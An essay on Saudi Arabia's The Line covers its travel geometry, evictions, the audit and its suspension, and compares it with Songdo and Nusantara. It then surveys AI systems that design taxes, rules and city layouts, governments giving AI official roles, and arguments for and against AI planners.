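The 2022 design for The Line consisted of two parallel mirrored buildings, each 500 metres high, running from the Red Sea coast into the desert. Nine million people, about a quarter of Saudi Arabia's population, would live there without cars or streets. Basic services would be within a five-minute walk, and a train would cross the city in 20 minutes. All the energy would come from renewable sources.

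NEOM planned to pay residents of The Line for their data, which artificial intelligence would use to monitor the city and look for ways to improve daily life. Vincent Mosco, who studies digital rights, warned that this could produce a "surveillance city", partly because it would distort people's consent. A NEOM executive replied that the company was working on privacy and that Saudi Arabia had a data protection law. No one has lived in The Line, so neither view has been tested.

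The timetable was very short. The first residents were to arrive as early as 2025, and builders were to finish 16 kilometres by 2030, when NEOM's executives expected the city to have 1.5 million residents. In 2022 the crown prince said the first phase would cost 1.2 trillion riyals ($320 billion) and PIF would provide half.

### The distance between two residents

In 2023 Rafael Prieto-Curiel and Dániel Kondor worked out how The Line's shape would affect travel. Prieto-Curiel calls a line "the least efficient possible shape of a city" in *Why Saudi Arabia’s “The Line” is not a revolution in urban living*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where they did the work.

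Suppose people live evenly along a line of length L, and pick two of them at random. Their homes cut the line into three pieces. None of the three is likelier to be long than the others, so each averages a third of the line, and the middle piece is the distance between the two homes:

D(line) = L/3 = 170/3 ≈ 57 km

The Line would cover 170 × 0.2 = 34 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius R of √(34/π), or about 3.3 kilometres, and a standard result gives the average distance between two random points inside it:

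D(circle) = 128R/(45π) ≈ 0.905 × 3.3 ≈ 3 km

Two residents of The Line would live, on average, about 19 times as far apart as two residents of a round city with the same area and population. In Johannesburg, which covers 50 times as much land as The Line, the average distance between residents is 33 kilometres. An evenly settled Line would score about 19 on the dispersion index, compared with about 2.5 for Brasília.

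Milder stretching also increases the distances within a city. In the model from *A scaling model for measuring the morphology of African cities* (2022), the average distance between buildings doubles if a city's elongation rises from 1, the value for a circle, to 4.

The shape also limits how many people a resident can reach on foot. If people will walk up to a kilometre, a resident can reach two of The Line's 170 kilometres, or 1.2 per cent of the population. Complexity Science Hub gives 24 per cent for the circle, which seems too high. Based on the geometry, the same one-kilometre walk would reach about 8 per cent of the circle's population, still nearly seven times the share in The Line.

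Most people would therefore need the train. For everyone to live within walking distance of a station, The Line would need at least 86 stations, about two kilometres apart. By a rough calculation, a train that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, much like a metro train, would reach about 160 kilometres an hour halfway between two stations and take 90 seconds to travel from one to the next. With 30 seconds at each platform, it would average 60 kilometres an hour, and the average journey of 57 kilometres would take 57 minutes. Prieto-Curiel and Kondor estimate 60 minutes, with at least 47 per cent of residents travelling for longer. They say that 25 million people in Seoul commute for less than 50 minutes.

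NEOM proposed a fast railway that would cover the Line's 170 kilometres in 20 minutes. That requires an average speed of 510 kilometres an hour, which a train can't reach if it stops every few minutes. Prieto-Curiel and Kondor considered express trains that stop at only a handful of stations, but most passengers would then have to change to a slow train at one or both ends of the journey, which would use up much of the time saved.

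NEOM's other answer was that people would seldom need to go far, because shops, schools and jobs would be close by. Kondor objects that people also want to look for work or go to concerts outside their own neighbourhood. NEOM's case is still better than the 57-kilometre figure suggests, because people don't commute to random addresses. The Line would hold about 53,000 people per kilometre. Even on the slow train, someone near the middle could travel 20 kilometres in either direction in 20 minutes, a range that would include some 2.1 million people, enough for a respectable job market. In the circle, though, all nine million people would live within 6.6 kilometres of one another.

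The circle wouldn't be a sensible city either, with 265,000 people per square kilometre, ten times the density of Manhattan. But if it were twice as wide, it would be about as crowded as the inner districts of Manila, and residents would still live only 6 kilometres apart on average. It also wouldn't need 500-metre towers, which take enormous quantities of steel and concrete. Philip Oldfield of the University of New South Wales estimated that making the materials for The Line would release about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the promise of renewable energy didn't cover.

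Prieto-Curiel and Kondor liked parts of the plan, including the absence of cars. Their main doubt, quoted in Dezeen's *Researchers propose Saudis turn The Line into The Circle to improve mobility*, is whether the linear form, the plan's one "truly unique attribute", suits a new city. Prieto-Curiel suspects that branding and social media videos influenced the choice of form.

If so, The Line is an odd example of top-down optimization. Chinese housing officials started with a goal, an hour of winter sun, and calculated the layout from it. At NEOM the layout came first, and engineers then had to find a railway that would make it work. The project is better evidence of what happens when one person can dictate a design than of what happens when planners pursue a measure too hard.

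### The people already there

Many of the people living on the site belonged to the Huwaitat tribe. The authorities demolished at least two villages, Qayal and al-Khuraybah, according to Middle East Eye's *The Line*, which reports on a Financial Times investigation from November 2025. In April 2020, nine months before the public first heard of The Line, security forces shot and killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti at his home after he had posted videos opposing the evictions.

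Dezeen's *Saudi Arabia lowers predicted number of residents at The Line by 2030* cites the human rights organisation ALQST, which reported in 2022 that three men faced the death penalty after the authorities had forcibly evicted them. The following year, the UN Human Rights Council expressed "alarm". Middle East Eye reports that nearly 50 members of the tribe were arrested for resisting eviction and that five were sentenced to death. It also reports a claim by one former Saudi intelligence official that leaders had given the security forces "kill orders" to put down protests against the demolitions.

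The Huwaitat had no courts to protect them, as property owners in Paris did, and could not strike, as Chandigarh's builders did. Of the cities considered here, The Line comes closest to meeting Scott's four conditions for disaster. Its planners had great faith in technical design and wanted detailed data on every resident, and an authoritarian state backed them against people who could not safely object.

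### What reached the crown prince

Planners and engineers knew about many of the problems early. One planner told the Financial Times that the crown prince insisted on a height of 500 metres and a width of 200, despite advice that 100 metres would be more feasible. Someone had also told him early on that a train could run from the airport to the coast in 20 minutes, "so he wanted one". The planner described fear at design exhibitions, where people would "just mimic whatever he had to say", and a former employee said the remaining task was to let him down gently. These sources are anonymous and have a reason to blame the crown prince, but the Financial Times interviewed more than 20 people, and an internal audit is consistent with their accounts.

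Members of NEOM's board received the audit of more than 100 pages in spring 2024. The Wall Street Journal obtained it and published its findings a year later. According to heise online's *Saudi Arabia*, the newspaper described "a dance of mutual deception", in which the crown prince had fantastic plans and managers hid the problems and real costs from him. The auditors found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of the finances by some managers, at times with help from the consulting firm McKinsey. A NEOM spokeswoman accused the newspaper of misinterpreting the material.

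The manipulation involved raising forecast revenue to offset higher costs. Suppose a resort will cost $10 billion and earn $1 billion a year, a return of 10 per cent. If the cost doubles, the return drops to 5 per cent and the board may cancel the project. But if the managers also double the room rates in the forecast, the projected return goes back to 10 per cent, even without evidence that guests will pay the new price. According to NDTV, a 2023 review of Trojena, NEOM's mountain ski resort, found that costs had risen by $10 billion, and forecasters reportedly tripled or quadrupled hotel room rates to compensate.

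The forecast return was used to judge whether a project was worth building, but the managers who wanted approval also chose the assumptions behind the forecast. The overweight Soviet chandeliers reached customers who could object to them, whereas NEOM's hotels had no guests yet who could object to the price.

A draft board presentation put the cost of the whole of NEOM at $8.8 trillion by 2080, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget, with $370 billion needed by 2035. These figures come from the Wall Street Journal article, which the blog Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted as *What Went Wrong at Saudi Arabia’s Futuristic Metropolis in the Desert*.

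Managers did not welcome reports of danger on the building sites either. When three workers' deaths led to an emergency meeting, Wayne Borg, who ran NEOM's media division, complained on a recording about having to "have a meeting on a Sunday night" (Fortune, 2024). Nadhmi al-Nasr, then the chief executive, boasted of driving everyone "like a slave". In 2024 a guardrail collapsed on a Pakistani engineer, Abdul Wali Skandar Khan, and killed him. According to Middle East Eye, neither NEOM nor the Saudi authorities investigated his death properly. Someone working for such managers would hesitate to report a hazard or a budget overrun.

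Some bad news did reach board members, who received the audit, but it seems to have changed little at first. In April 2024, after press reports of cuts, the economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, said there was "no change in scale". NEOM replaced al-Nasr that November. In February 2025, NEOM announced the start of construction on The Line's first segment, a marina district for more than 200,000 people. PIF suspended work in September 2025, about a year and a half after the board had seen the audit.

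### From 20 modules to a port

The first phase of The Line had shrunk from 20 modules to three by 2023, long before the suspension, while officials continued to present the full plan in public. Martin (2026), in *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, reports that NEOM's forecast of residents by 2030 dropped from 1.5 million to 300,000 in about 2024 and is now no more than 100,000. Designers are reworking The Line to make it cheaper, but there is no date for new funding.

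Stopping is also expensive. Semafor's *Saudi’s NEOM faces $16 billion bill to cancel contracts* puts spending on NEOM so far at $64 billion. The budget for 2026 to 2030 sets aside 60 billion riyals ($16 billion) to release contractors from their agreements, compared with 40 billion riyals for new development. The trade magazine ENR valued one group of cancelled contracts, which included a 12.5-kilometre railway tunnel, at more than $6 billion.

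Saudi officials describe this as a change of priorities. In April 2026 PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said that The Line was not vital before 2030 and that no project had been cancelled. That may be formally true, but NEOM was cancelling contracts to build parts of The Line. The finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said in 2025 that the government would defer or cancel projects "without blinking" and was not concerned with "ego". An unnamed official was blunter in a remark to The Times, quoted by Dezeen: "We rushed at 100 miles an hour." The official added that the country was now running deficits.

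The retreat began before the war with Iran, which has since strained Saudi finances further. Martin reports that deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about feasibility had already forced a reassessment.

The cuts continued through 2026. In August, Times Higher Education's *Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans* reported that official references to a planned research university had disappeared and that its president had moved to another project. On 4 October, Reuters cited two sources as saying that the government had indefinitely postponed the $2.5 billion, 46,000-seat stadium planned for The Line, a venue for the 2034 football World Cup. The tournament's hosting authority did not answer questions about it, according to the Gulf Times version of the story, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026). Hochwarth notes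 that NEOM's website now promises "phased, demand-led" development. This is close to what Bertaud recommends and very different from the original plan for The Line, whose full length the crown prince chose in advance.

Most new development money is going to Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city. Its port became valuable when the war closed the Strait of Hormuz and importers needed a route through the Red Sea. On 22 October 2026, two Saudi companies, Humain and DataVolt, announced a preliminary agreement with the AI cloud company Nebius for a large AI campus there, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026).

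### Whether stopping counts as correction

Shihabi (2026), in *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, argues that the government deserves credit for changing course decisively and not treating the original blueprint as "sacrosanct". He accepts that the concept risked getting ahead of its execution, but does not see the willingness to change course as a weakness.

He has a point. Governments often finish bad projects because they have already spent so much on them. The crown prince is still in power, yet has let his own project stop, and $64 billion is only about a sixth of what the draft presentation said NEOM would need by 2035. If he had insisted on building The Line at its full length, the waste would have been many times greater.

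The word "decisively" is harder to accept. Advice that the structure was too tall came early, the first phase had lost most of its modules by 2023, and the audit reached board members in 2024. Private investors had stayed away for even longer, which was also a warning. Foreign direct investment in Saudi Arabia was $26 billion in 2023, against an official goal of $100 billion a year by 2030. Hayek would have seen the investors' reluctance as useful information from people with their own money at stake. The state could ignore it as long as it could fund the work itself from oil revenue and borrowing.

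So the government corrected the plan when money ran short. A shortage is crude feedback, because a government can learn from it that it can't afford everything, but not which part of the plan is wrong. If oil revenue had been higher, the government might well have kept a plan in which residents lived an average of 57 kilometres apart, a distance anyone could have calculated before the digging began in 2021.

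It also corrects only for the costs that the state has to pay. NEOM can cancel a tunnelling contract by paying the contractor a penalty set in the contract, but the people of al-Khuraybah had no such clause to protect them when they lost their village.

### Songdo and Nusantara

Songdo, in South Korea, provides some evidence about data-run services because people live there. Construction began in the early 2000s on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon, west of Seoul. Estimates usually put the cost of its central business district at about $40 billion. Cameras and sensors send information about traffic and public safety to a central control room, and pneumatic pipes carry household rubbish to collection plants.

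Plans for the whole of Songdo allowed for about 265,000 residents, and more than 200,000 lived there by the mid-2020s. Journalists who visited in the 2010s met residents who liked the parks and tidy streets but found the place so quiet that it felt lonely. New flats within reach of Seoul probably attracted more people than the control room did, so Songdo's growth fits Bertaud's exception for satellite towns. Fewer foreign companies came than its promoters had hoped, but the city adapted and became a centre for biotechnology. Firms could build laboratories on separate plots along ordinary streets, which The Line would not have had.

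Nusantara is a new capital that Indonesia is building on Borneo, more than a thousand kilometres from Jakarta. President Joko Widodo announced the move in 2019, partly because Jakarta is crowded and sinking. His government planned for about 1.9 million residents by 2045. It expected the city to cost 466 trillion rupiah (roughly $30 billion), with the state paying about a fifth and investors paying most of the rest.

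Prabowo Subianto succeeded him in October 2024 and slowed the work. The new government set aside about 49 trillion rupiah for the five years to 2029, only a little more than the state had budgeted for 2024 alone. In 2025 Prabowo narrowed the aim to making Nusantara the "political capital" by 2028. About 10,000 people lived there late that year, most of them construction workers. Villagers who were there before the project, including some from the Indigenous Balik community, have complained of lost land and worse flooding.

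Brazilian politicians feared that a successor would drop an unfinished capital. This has partly happened in Indonesia, because the new president had other uses for the money. But the change of president also gave the country a chance to reconsider the project's pace through an ordinary election, before most of the planned residents had moved.

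## AI systems that design rules and plans, 2020 to 2026

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chose the form of The Line, and artificial intelligence would only have helped to run it. Since 2020, researchers have built programs that make some of the design choices, by searching for tax rates, rules for sharing money or neighbourhood layouts. So far these programs have worked mostly in simulations and paid experiments. Separately, some governments have given AI systems official titles or drafting work, but they have usually handed over much less power than their announcements suggest.

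### A simulated tax-setter

The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced in *The AI Economist* (2020). A fuller version came from Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, which a journal published in 2022. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. It works as follows:

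1. Four or ten simulated workers move around a small map, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. Each worker's own score rises with coins and falls with work, and an extra coin adds less the more coins the worker already has.
2. At the start of each of ten tax years, a simulated tax-setter chooses a rate for each income band. It has data on what workers earn and trade, but not on how skilled they are. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.
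3. The program gives the whole society a score, which is equality multiplied by output. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all.
4. The workers and the tax-setter adjust their behaviour to raise their own scores, and the simulation starts again. Training continued for a billion simulated steps.

Suppose that without taxes four workers end up with 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Output is 100 and equality is 0.4, so the score is 40. With a tax, the richest worker builds less, and the four end up with 18, 18, 18 and 36 coins. Output falls to 90 but equality rises to 0.8, so the score rises to 72 and the tax-setter will move towards that tax.

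Training is difficult because the workers and the tax-setter learn at the same time, so the tax-setter may settle on taxes that suit how workers used to behave. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise under random tax rates before the tax-setter began to learn.

They first tried the method in a simpler economy, where 100 workers chose only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the best taxes in such an economy, and the program arrived at nearly the same rates. In the four-worker economy with trade, its taxes scored 12 per cent higher than Saez's on equality multiplied by output, and 8 per cent higher on a second measure, which adds up the workers' satisfaction and gives more weight to those on low incomes. With ten workers, the gains were smaller: 8.6 and 2 per cent.

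Saez's formula did worse here because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, when the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less from selling them.

The simulated workers also avoided tax in a way that nobody had programmed. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 20 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 80. The better-paid workers learned to bunch their income like this, but the program's taxes still scored higher than the alternatives.

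Real taxpayers have many more choices, such as emigrating, hiding income, hiring an accountant or voting the government out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the AI Economist and adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on which welfare measure the researcher picks. In Zheng and colleagues' results, for example, Saez's taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on the second score but often lost to it on equality times output.

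It would also have been hard to persuade voters to accept the program's taxes. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, describes marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes. Zheng and colleagues describe a less regular pattern, with the highest rates on middle incomes. They say they can't explain the schedules intuitively and warn that the results are not ready for use as real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), gives the same warning.

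### Taxpayers played by language models

Later researchers tried to make the workers more lifelike. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play 100 workers, each with a short biography based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose their weekly hours, and a language model playing the tax-setter reads past scores and proposes new rates for the seven federal income bands.

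The paper's summary states that these taxes improve on Saez's, but its results show the opposite. The language model's taxes scored 93 per cent higher than current US rates, while a version of Saez's method scored 114 per cent higher. The size of these gains depends heavily on the scoring formula, which divides each worker's satisfaction by income. A worker on $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as one on $200,000, a rule that Congress has never adopted.

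Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the tax-setter. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year and the score fluctuated.

The language model in these experiments was small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current model might well set better taxes. The simulated taxpayers are harder to fix, because somebody has to show that they behave like real people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal, with 100 language-model residents. When 20 residents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each, they spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money, whereas real households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

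In a simulation by Regmi and colleagues, business takings rose more than fourfold when tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, but wages barely moved and owners almost never changed a price. Switching to another language model changed every measured outcome. A finance ministry that tested a cash payment on these simulated residents would conclude that the payment hardly raises spending, and would probably be wrong. Both models were fairly small, so stronger ones may behave more like people, but a ministry would need to check that before relying on the results.

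### Votes as the score

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), by a team led by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, used votes as the score to avoid choosing a measure of welfare. In its game, four players receive coins each round, and one of them often gets more than the rest. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides the fund among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so each player does best by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others put in.

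Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement learning program then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted in a paid final round. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

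The resulting rule is based on the share of their own coins that players put in, so a poor player who gives 2 coins out of 4 does as well as a rich one who gives 5 out of 10. Players who put in less than about half get almost nothing back.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66% |
| Each player's contribution back with the growth | 61% |
| Payment by share of own coins put in, with no extra penalty | 55% |
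| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training | 63% |

In the most unequal games, the AI's rule got 47 per cent against the third rival in the table, close enough to half that the difference could be chance. The fourth rival's result shows why the human data mattered. That program, trained on self-interested players, directed most of the fund to the poorer players, who were in the majority. The rich player then stopped contributing, and even the poorer players lost out.

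People voted after about half an hour, with small sums at stake, which is a much easier test than living under a rule for years. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising votes may favour a majority at a minority's expense. They present the method as a way to develop policies for elected officials to consider, and reject "AI government".

Part of the same team returned to the problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). This time they trained the program to maximise what players took home from a shared pool, which shrinks when players take money out and grows when they give some back. With real players, it produced about 2.5 times the total gain of the best simple rule, with much less inequality. It often cut off players who gave too little back, but only briefly. It was less successful at keeping everyone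 in the game. About 65 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, and all four players were still taking part in only 55 per cent of those, or 36 per cent of all games.

The researchers then studied the program's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that copied it. The simpler rule worked equally well, and players preferred it. This may be the most useful result for governments, because officials could publish such a rule, debate it, and apply it without AI.

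*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case in which people share many small, overlapping pools. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a program is learning from them may change their behaviour to get a better rule. They judged that the field was still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2025.

### Neighbourhoods and a metro

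Yu Zheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to city layout in 2023. *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024) outlines a method that matches theirs. The program treats a map as a network of neighbouring plots and streets. It places one land use at a time, such as a school or a park, and then adds road segments. It receives one score after placing all the land uses and another after finishing the roads. After many attempts, its plans beat those of human designers on the measures in the score.

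The human designers may also have cared about things the score didn't measure. The program draws what Bertaud would call a land-use plan. But according to *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program doesn't set building density, check whether public transport could carry the residents, or account for what already stands on the land.

Newer systems add language models. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) uses one to suggest a function for each area in districts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, and reinforcement learning to improve the choices. It gives every goal equal weight and adds up the results, so a gain in one goal always makes up for an equal loss in another, an assumption residents might not share. *CityPlanner* (2026) tests a language-model agent on 5,670 planning problems drawn from maps of Chinese cities, covering land, roads and stations. An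 automatic evaluator marks the answers, so the test can compare thousands of plans without trying them out on residents.

Cosentino's *Optimal Urban Transport Design in a Quantitative Spatial Model* (2026) asks a question about a city that people did build: what metro should Paris have chosen in 1896? The study uses a standard search method called simulated annealing, not a system that learns. The search starts from a random network. At each step it reroutes, adds or removes a line, and an economic model like the one Loumeau used for the new towns around Paris recalculates everyone's choices. The score, W, is the gain in property values divided by the cost of construction. If the new network scores higher, the search keeps it. If it scores lower, the search keeps it with probability

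P = exp[σ·(W(new) − W(old))]

where σ rises from 1 to 30 during the search. A change that lowers W from 8.0 to 7.9 has a 90 per cent chance of surviving at the start and about 5 per cent at the end. The search therefore explores widely at first and becomes stricter later, which helps it avoid settling on the first decent network. Cosentino ran 500 searches of 2,000 steps each, which meant solving the model a million times.

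The final networks produced benefits averaging 7.9 times their cost, but they differed greatly. One with 31 stations and another with 51 both had a ratio of 8.1. More stations appeared in the richer west when Cosentino maximised the combined gains of high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and more appeared in the east when the goal was to help whichever group gained less.

Cosentino then compared four historical proposals with the stations the searches had chosen most often. Paris adopted the plan by the engineer Fulgence Bienvenüe, which scored 141, while the other three scored between 6 and 15. Cosentino concludes that the city made an economically sound choice, because Bienvenüe ran his lines under Haussmann's boulevards, where workers could dig from the street. Cosentino estimates that this was about a third cheaper per kilometre than tunnelling.

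The saving was real, but much of the huge margin probably comes from how the index is calculated. It divides each station's weight by its distance from the proposed line, so a station 5 metres away counts 100 times as much as an equally popular one 500 metres away. Cosentino had also added candidate stations along the boulevards, where Bienvenüe's lines ran. A direct comparison of the four plans' gains in the economic model would be more convincing.

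### What governments have handed over

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. It had begun that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent free of corruption". But a presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he kept the authority. The government gave few details of how people would oversee it. The honesty of Diella's decisions would still depend on the people who controlled its data and instructions, and that December anti-corruption prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that had developed it of rigging tenders.

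The United Arab Emirates set up an office in April 2025 to use AI in lawmaking. The government planned to link its laws to court rulings and public services so that an AI system could track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. In June the government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. In both roles, AI advises the country's rulers, who make the decisions, but most residents cannot vote them out if they follow bad advice.

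Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025, when it announced an AI board member with a vote. This gives the system real but limited power, since its vote is one of several on the board of a state company.

Using AI to draft rules may matter more than giving it an official title. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft federal regulations in minutes instead of months. Officials would still have to approve the rules and, in most cases, invite public comment. But an official who had to approve 40 drafts in an eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each, and at that speed approval can become a formality even if no one decided to give up control.

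Less publicised systems have already affected people's lives. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) cites SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from several sources to look for welfare fraud and helped determine whom the state investigated. SyRI discriminated against minorities and breached the right to privacy.

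### Proposals for rule by AI

Some writers want AI to have more authority. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish between a government using AI to automate a rule, by applying it to individual cases, and using AI to optimise, by searching for the rule that best achieves a goal. Sparks and Jayaram defended automation in a 2022 article, *Rule by Automation*. They argue that a person who depends on an official's discretion is subject to that official's arbitrary will. A machine that applies the same rule to everyone removes this dependence, so in their view people should support it for the same reasons they support the rule of law. Their argument is strong where officials are corrupt or prejudiced, but weaker where the rule is bad, as in Tlemcen, where Bertaud used his discretion to let families build the courtyard houses that the code forbade.

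The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra went further in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that politics involves complex problems with huge amounts of data, which AI may come to handle better than people. He concludes that objections about participation, accountability and transparency don't defeat the idea, as long as people still set society's basic goals and can take back control. César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, proposed in 2018 that each citizen have a software agent that learns their views and votes on laws for them, since few people have time to study every bill. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012 that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would watch over the world and prevent disasters while people worked out how to develop more powerful technology safely.

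Mökander and Schroeder question optimisation even when it works. They imagine a state that uses AI to find the taxes that most reduce inequality, which they think is possible. They object that such a system would pursue one value at the expense of others that citizens care about, override people's own sense of what they owe one another, and weaken the idea that people govern themselves. The one benefit they see is that a government has to write down its goal before a machine can pursue it, so the public can debate the goal openly.

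AI developers say they want people to stay in charge. The Model Spec (revised October 2026), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists human agency among its values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. The companies use these documents to guide how they train their models, but governments decide whether to put a model in charge of tenders or permits.

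## Whether the cities' record applies to AI planners

The argument for applying the cities' record to AI planners has four steps:

1. Several planned cities imposed heavy costs on people, especially those whom the plan displaced or left out.
2. The costs arose because the planners calculated badly, lacked local knowledge, pursued poor measures, couldn't easily correct mistakes, or didn't have to answer to the people affected.
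3. AI systems that design cities, taxes or other social arrangements would have the same faults.
4. They would therefore impose similar costs.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI planners would have those five faults, and the answer differs by fault. The argument holds even if they don't have all five, because a planner that calculates perfectly can still evict people who have no vote.

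The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar comparison in *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written just after James C. Scott's death. He writes that officials in the 1960s believed they could plan cities for "abstract citizens", and that Silicon Valley's founders believed algorithms with the right objective would make the world more harmonious. He considers projects like Brasília closely related to Facebook's attempt to connect everyone through software. But a similar attitude is weak evidence that the results will be similar. People chose to join Facebook and could close an account in minutes, while the families whom Brazil's government moved to Ceilândia had far less choice. Farrell also thinks Scott was much better at criticism than at offering an alternative, since hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to live without modern states and markets. The argument from the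 cities has the same weakness, because it identifies what an AI planner might do wrong without showing that some other arrangement would do better.

### Calculation

In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that socialist planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. By 1967 he thought a computer could solve the equations for those prices in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and a poor one, because prices overshoot before they settle and people lose money in the meantime. He still wanted to keep the market for consumer goods. He thought some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against what people bought.

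The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how long the calculation would take. He used linear programming, a method that finds the highest total value of output when resources are limited and each extra unit of a product needs the same inputs as the last. The best methods he knew of were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to

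(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 1,000^3.5, or 30 billion, times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a planner has to treat the same coat in each place as a separate product. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion quantities, and the computation would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

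Shalizi found no easy way to reduce the computation. Accepting a less accurate plan saves little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. As far as anyone knew, calculating only the prices at which firms would trade was as hard as calculating the whole plan. Planners could divide the work among many computers working independently, but each computer would then behave much like a firm in a market. Real economies are also harder to plan than the formula assumes. An airline must pay for fuel and crew even if a plane is nearly empty, and no general method handles such fixed costs quickly.

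By late 2026, limits on calculation are the weakest reason to expect AI planners to repeat the cities' failures. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years depends on the best guarantee on computing time known in 2012. If computing time grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, the same plan would take about 17 minutes. He saw no reason to expect such a method, but AI systems now discover algorithms and prove theorems that had eluded experts for decades, so it would be unwise to rely on this limit. An AI planner also needs only a plan for one town, or one tax, that is better than what officials would otherwise adopt, rather than the best possible plan for an entire economy.

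Slow calculation explains little about the cities' problems. Lack of a computer was not the reason Lúcio Costa put Brasília's workers 25 kilometres from their jobs. Finding the average distance between residents of The Line only required dividing its 170-kilometre length by three.

### What residents know

Hayek objected to planning from statistics because they leave out what people on the spot know. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) think language models could collect much of what is missing. They contrast "thin" descriptions, such as income or test scores, with "thick" ones, which explain in words what an activity means to the people doing it. People in the Trobriand Islands, for example, used to cross dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of these trades would make them look pointless, because it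 would omit the social standing the objects gave their holders.

Large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only people could write and interpret thick ones, and there were never enough people to do so for a whole city. Language models can now do part of this work. In Tlemcen, planners could have used a model to ask every applicant why the house needed a courtyard and so few windows on the street. Holston's interviews in Brasília began twenty years after the city opened, but an AI planner could interview every household before anyone settled on a layout. Costa had nothing comparable, which considerably weakens the inference from the cities' record to AI planners.

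Kommers and colleagues make their argument without reporting a trial, and they list unsolved difficulties. A system would have to keep the context of each remark, let conflicting interpretations stand, and notice when meanings change. If it turned 50,000 interviews into an average satisfaction score, the result would be as thin as any other statistic. Farrell adds that a language model has neither the explicit rules Scott distrusted nor the practical skill he admired. He leaves open whether such models will reduce the problems Scott described or make them worse.

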